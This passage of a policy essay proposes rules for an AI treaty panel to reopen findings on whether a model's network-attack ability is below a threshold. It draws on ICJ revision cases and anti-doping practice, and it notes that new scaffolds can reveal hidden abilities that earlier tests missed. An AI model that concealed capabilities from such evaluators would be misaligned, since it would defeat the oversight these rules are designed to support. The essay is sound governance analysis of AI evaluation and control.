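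In the 2003 case, Yugoslavia sought revision of the Court's 1996 judgment that it could hear Bosnia's genocide claim against Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia had joined the United Nations as a new member in 2000, and argued that this showed it had not been a party to the Court's Statute in 1996. The Court refused by ten votes to three. It held that an event several years after a judgment does not count as a new fact, and that Yugoslavia was relying on the legal consequences of such an event.

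State A could face the same objection if it asked to reopen the May finding under a rule like Article 61. It would argue that the weights always had the ability and the new scaffold only revealed it, and State B would reply that the scaffold didn't exist in May. State A has the better argument about the model, because the weights haven't changed, but a treaty should specify whether a new scaffold is grounds for reopening a finding instead of leaving that to the panel's interpretation.

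El Salvador's 2002 application was closer to a dispute over methods. In 1992 the International Court of Justice had decided that part of El Salvador's border with Honduras followed the present course of the river Goascorán. According to the Court's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003), El Salvador produced new scientific studies to show that the river had suddenly changed course, probably after a cyclone in 1762. It said that its civil war and the state of science in 1992 had made such studies impossible earlier. Honduras replied that new evidence is not a new fact, and that El Salvador could have done the studies in time.

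The Court didn't have to settle either point, because it found that the studies could not have changed the result. The 1992 judgment had rested on how El Salvador had treated the border since 1880, regardless of where the river had once run. The panel could use the same test and ask whether new evidence could change its finding. A new scaffold that raised the success rate from 20% to 30% wouldn't change a finding that the model is below 50%.

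Revision also implies criticism of the original decision. Punzhin (2019) explains in *Procedural law of the International Court of Justice* that if the Court admits an application for revision, the new fact means that the earlier decision can no longer count as validly reached. A treaty panel should avoid that implication, because its May finding was valid for the methods available in May. The experts would be reluctant to reopen a finding if doing so meant admitting a mistake.

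Anti-doping organisations can re-test old samples without reopening a decision. Under the 2027 World Anti-Doping Code, WADA or the organisation that collected a sample may order further analysis at any time after it tests negative. Other organisations need permission from one of the two. Under the Code in force since 2021, a case must begin within ten years of the alleged violation. The International Testing Agency reported that re-testing samples from the 2012 London Olympics led to 73 violations and the withdrawal of 31 medals.

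While revising the standard for handling doping cases, the drafters considered defining when somebody could reopen a final decision, but left this out of their consultation draft. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* gives three reasons: case law already allowed reopening, the people they consulted did not agree on a rule, and the team drafting the Code did not support one. The first reason wouldn't apply to a new AI treaty, which would have no case law. The lack of agreement is a reason to settle the rule before any state has a model at stake, since agreement would be even harder to reach afterwards.

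Most of the case law that sport relies on comes from Switzerland, whose highest court can send awards of the Court of Arbitration for Sport back for a new decision. In 2009 the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein received a two-year ban because her blood contained an abnormally high share of immature red cells. She blamed an inherited disorder. Two days after the arbitrators confirmed the ban, she learned of a new way to diagnose such disorders, and a doctor who used it reported that she had a mild one.

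In *Claudia Pechstein v. International Skating Union (ISU)* (2010), the Swiss Federal Tribunal refused to reopen the case on the basis of a new method for diagnosing a blood disorder. The judges objected that the method was unpublished and "scientifically hardly established", and that she hadn't shown why she could not have used it earlier. The arbitrators had also reasoned that the disorder wouldn't explain why her share of immature cells fell from about 3.5% to 1.4% in eleven days. In a cycling case, the same court held that a party should have raised a new WADA directive at the hearing, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejects annulment and revision of CAS award* (2009).

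Applicants sometimes succeed. Schellenberg Wittmer's *Swiss Supreme Court Upholds Request For Revision Of CAS Arbitration Award* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court sent back the award under which the American gymnast Jordan Chiles lost an Olympic bronze medal, because evidence discovered shortly after the award could have changed the outcome.

The Swiss judges were right to stop a losing party from trying new methods until one helped it. But Pechstein's case was about what she had done in February 2009, while a panel on AI must decide what people can do with a model from now on. A scaffold that lets the model break into networks is dangerous whether or not a journal has published it.

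### Rules for reopening a finding

A treaty could combine an expiry date with a short list of triggers:

A finding that a model is below the threshold expires on the date the panel sets. Before then, any member that obtains a new result has 60 days to ask the panel to reopen the finding, and must submit the scaffold and every transcript. The panel may also reopen a finding itself after a serious incident, a fault in the test or a marked rise in the scores of its older models. A finding that a model is above the threshold does not expire, but the member responsible may ask for a new test once a year, or at any time if it shows a fault in the original test.

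The 60-day limit should discourage a state from saving a result for a politically useful moment. El Salvador filed its application one day before the ten-year limit, and Honduras accused it of procedural bad faith. The yearly test is for models whose attacks no longer work because defences have improved. It is more generous than the EU's six-month wait in that the member needs no new reasons. Researchers outside governments couldn't apply, but they could send their results to the panel, which could act on them if one of its own triggers applied.

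The panel can check a new scaffold without years of validation by running it on the stored copy of the weights and on an older model, then reading the transcripts. It should be as cautious as the Swiss judges about a method that only infers a hidden ability, for example from a model's internal signals. It should accept such a method only after it has worked on models in which somebody has planted or removed abilities.

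If the panel reopens a finding and decides that a model did cross the threshold, a developer that still controls the model can withdraw it or move it to a secured facility. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, but the panel could still warn the people who defend networks, and treaty members could stop companies from offering the model as a service. The treaty should therefore require a much lower score before anyone publishes weights.

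Suppose the members want a published model to stay below 50% for three years, and the odds again double every six months. The odds would double six times, a factor of 64, so the model's success rate on the day of publication could be at most 1/65, or about 1.5%. To show that with 95% confidence, the panel would need 238 attempts without a success, which would cost about $28,600. That is a small sum, but a steady rate of improvement over three years is a bold assumption, and the members might prefer a wider margin.

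The members also have to decide what the developer may do while the panel reviews a finding. In sport, a positive test for most serious substances leads to an immediate provisional suspension. The athlete can have it lifted by showing that the case is "likely" to end without a violation. WADA defines "likely" as somewhat less than a balance of probability but much more than a mere possibility. An AI treaty could adopt a similar standard for lifting interim limits on a developer. As in sport, the limits should apply only after a test result, not on an accusation alone. They might bar the developer from publishing the weights or adding customers for three weeks but let existing customers keep their access.

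### A state that keeps applying

Suppose State A wants to damage State B's leading company, and applies every month to reopen a finding, each time with a slightly different scaffold. If every application brought three weeks of limits, the company could hardly take on a new customer all year, even if State A never won.

The panel could prevent most of this with a quick check before it imposes any limits. It would run State A's scaffold 20 times on the stored weights, at a cost of $2,400, and continue only if the model succeeded at least 11 times. If the model's true success rate with that scaffold is 35%, it passes this check about 5% of the time. Twelve applications in a year would then have about an even chance of causing at least one three-week limit. If the true rate is 70%, the model passes about 95% of the time, so the panel would rarely dismiss a serious warning.

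Repeated testing could also produce a wrong ban by chance. For a model just below the threshold, a full test of 50 attempts with a decision limit of 32 successes has about a 3.2% chance of a false alarm, so 12 tests in a year have about a one in three chance of producing at least one. The quick check before each full test lowers that to about 15%. The panel can reduce it further by combining the new results with those of all its earlier attempts using the same or a nearly identical scaffold, so that State A can't keep repeating the test until one batch passes the limit by chance.

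A fee would hardly deter a government from filing weak applications to reopen a finding, but it might be embarrassed if the panel published each failed application with its reasons. The treaty could also make a state wait six months before applying again if two of its applications fail within a year. That rule might block a state just when it has found something real, so the panel should be able to waive the wait if another member reproduces the result.

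It is safer to count failed applications by state than to limit the number of applications per model. Under a per-model limit, a government friendly to State B could protect it by using up the year's applications with scaffolds it knew would fail. If failures are counted by state, State A could ask its allies to apply in turn, but the quick check can deal with their applications.
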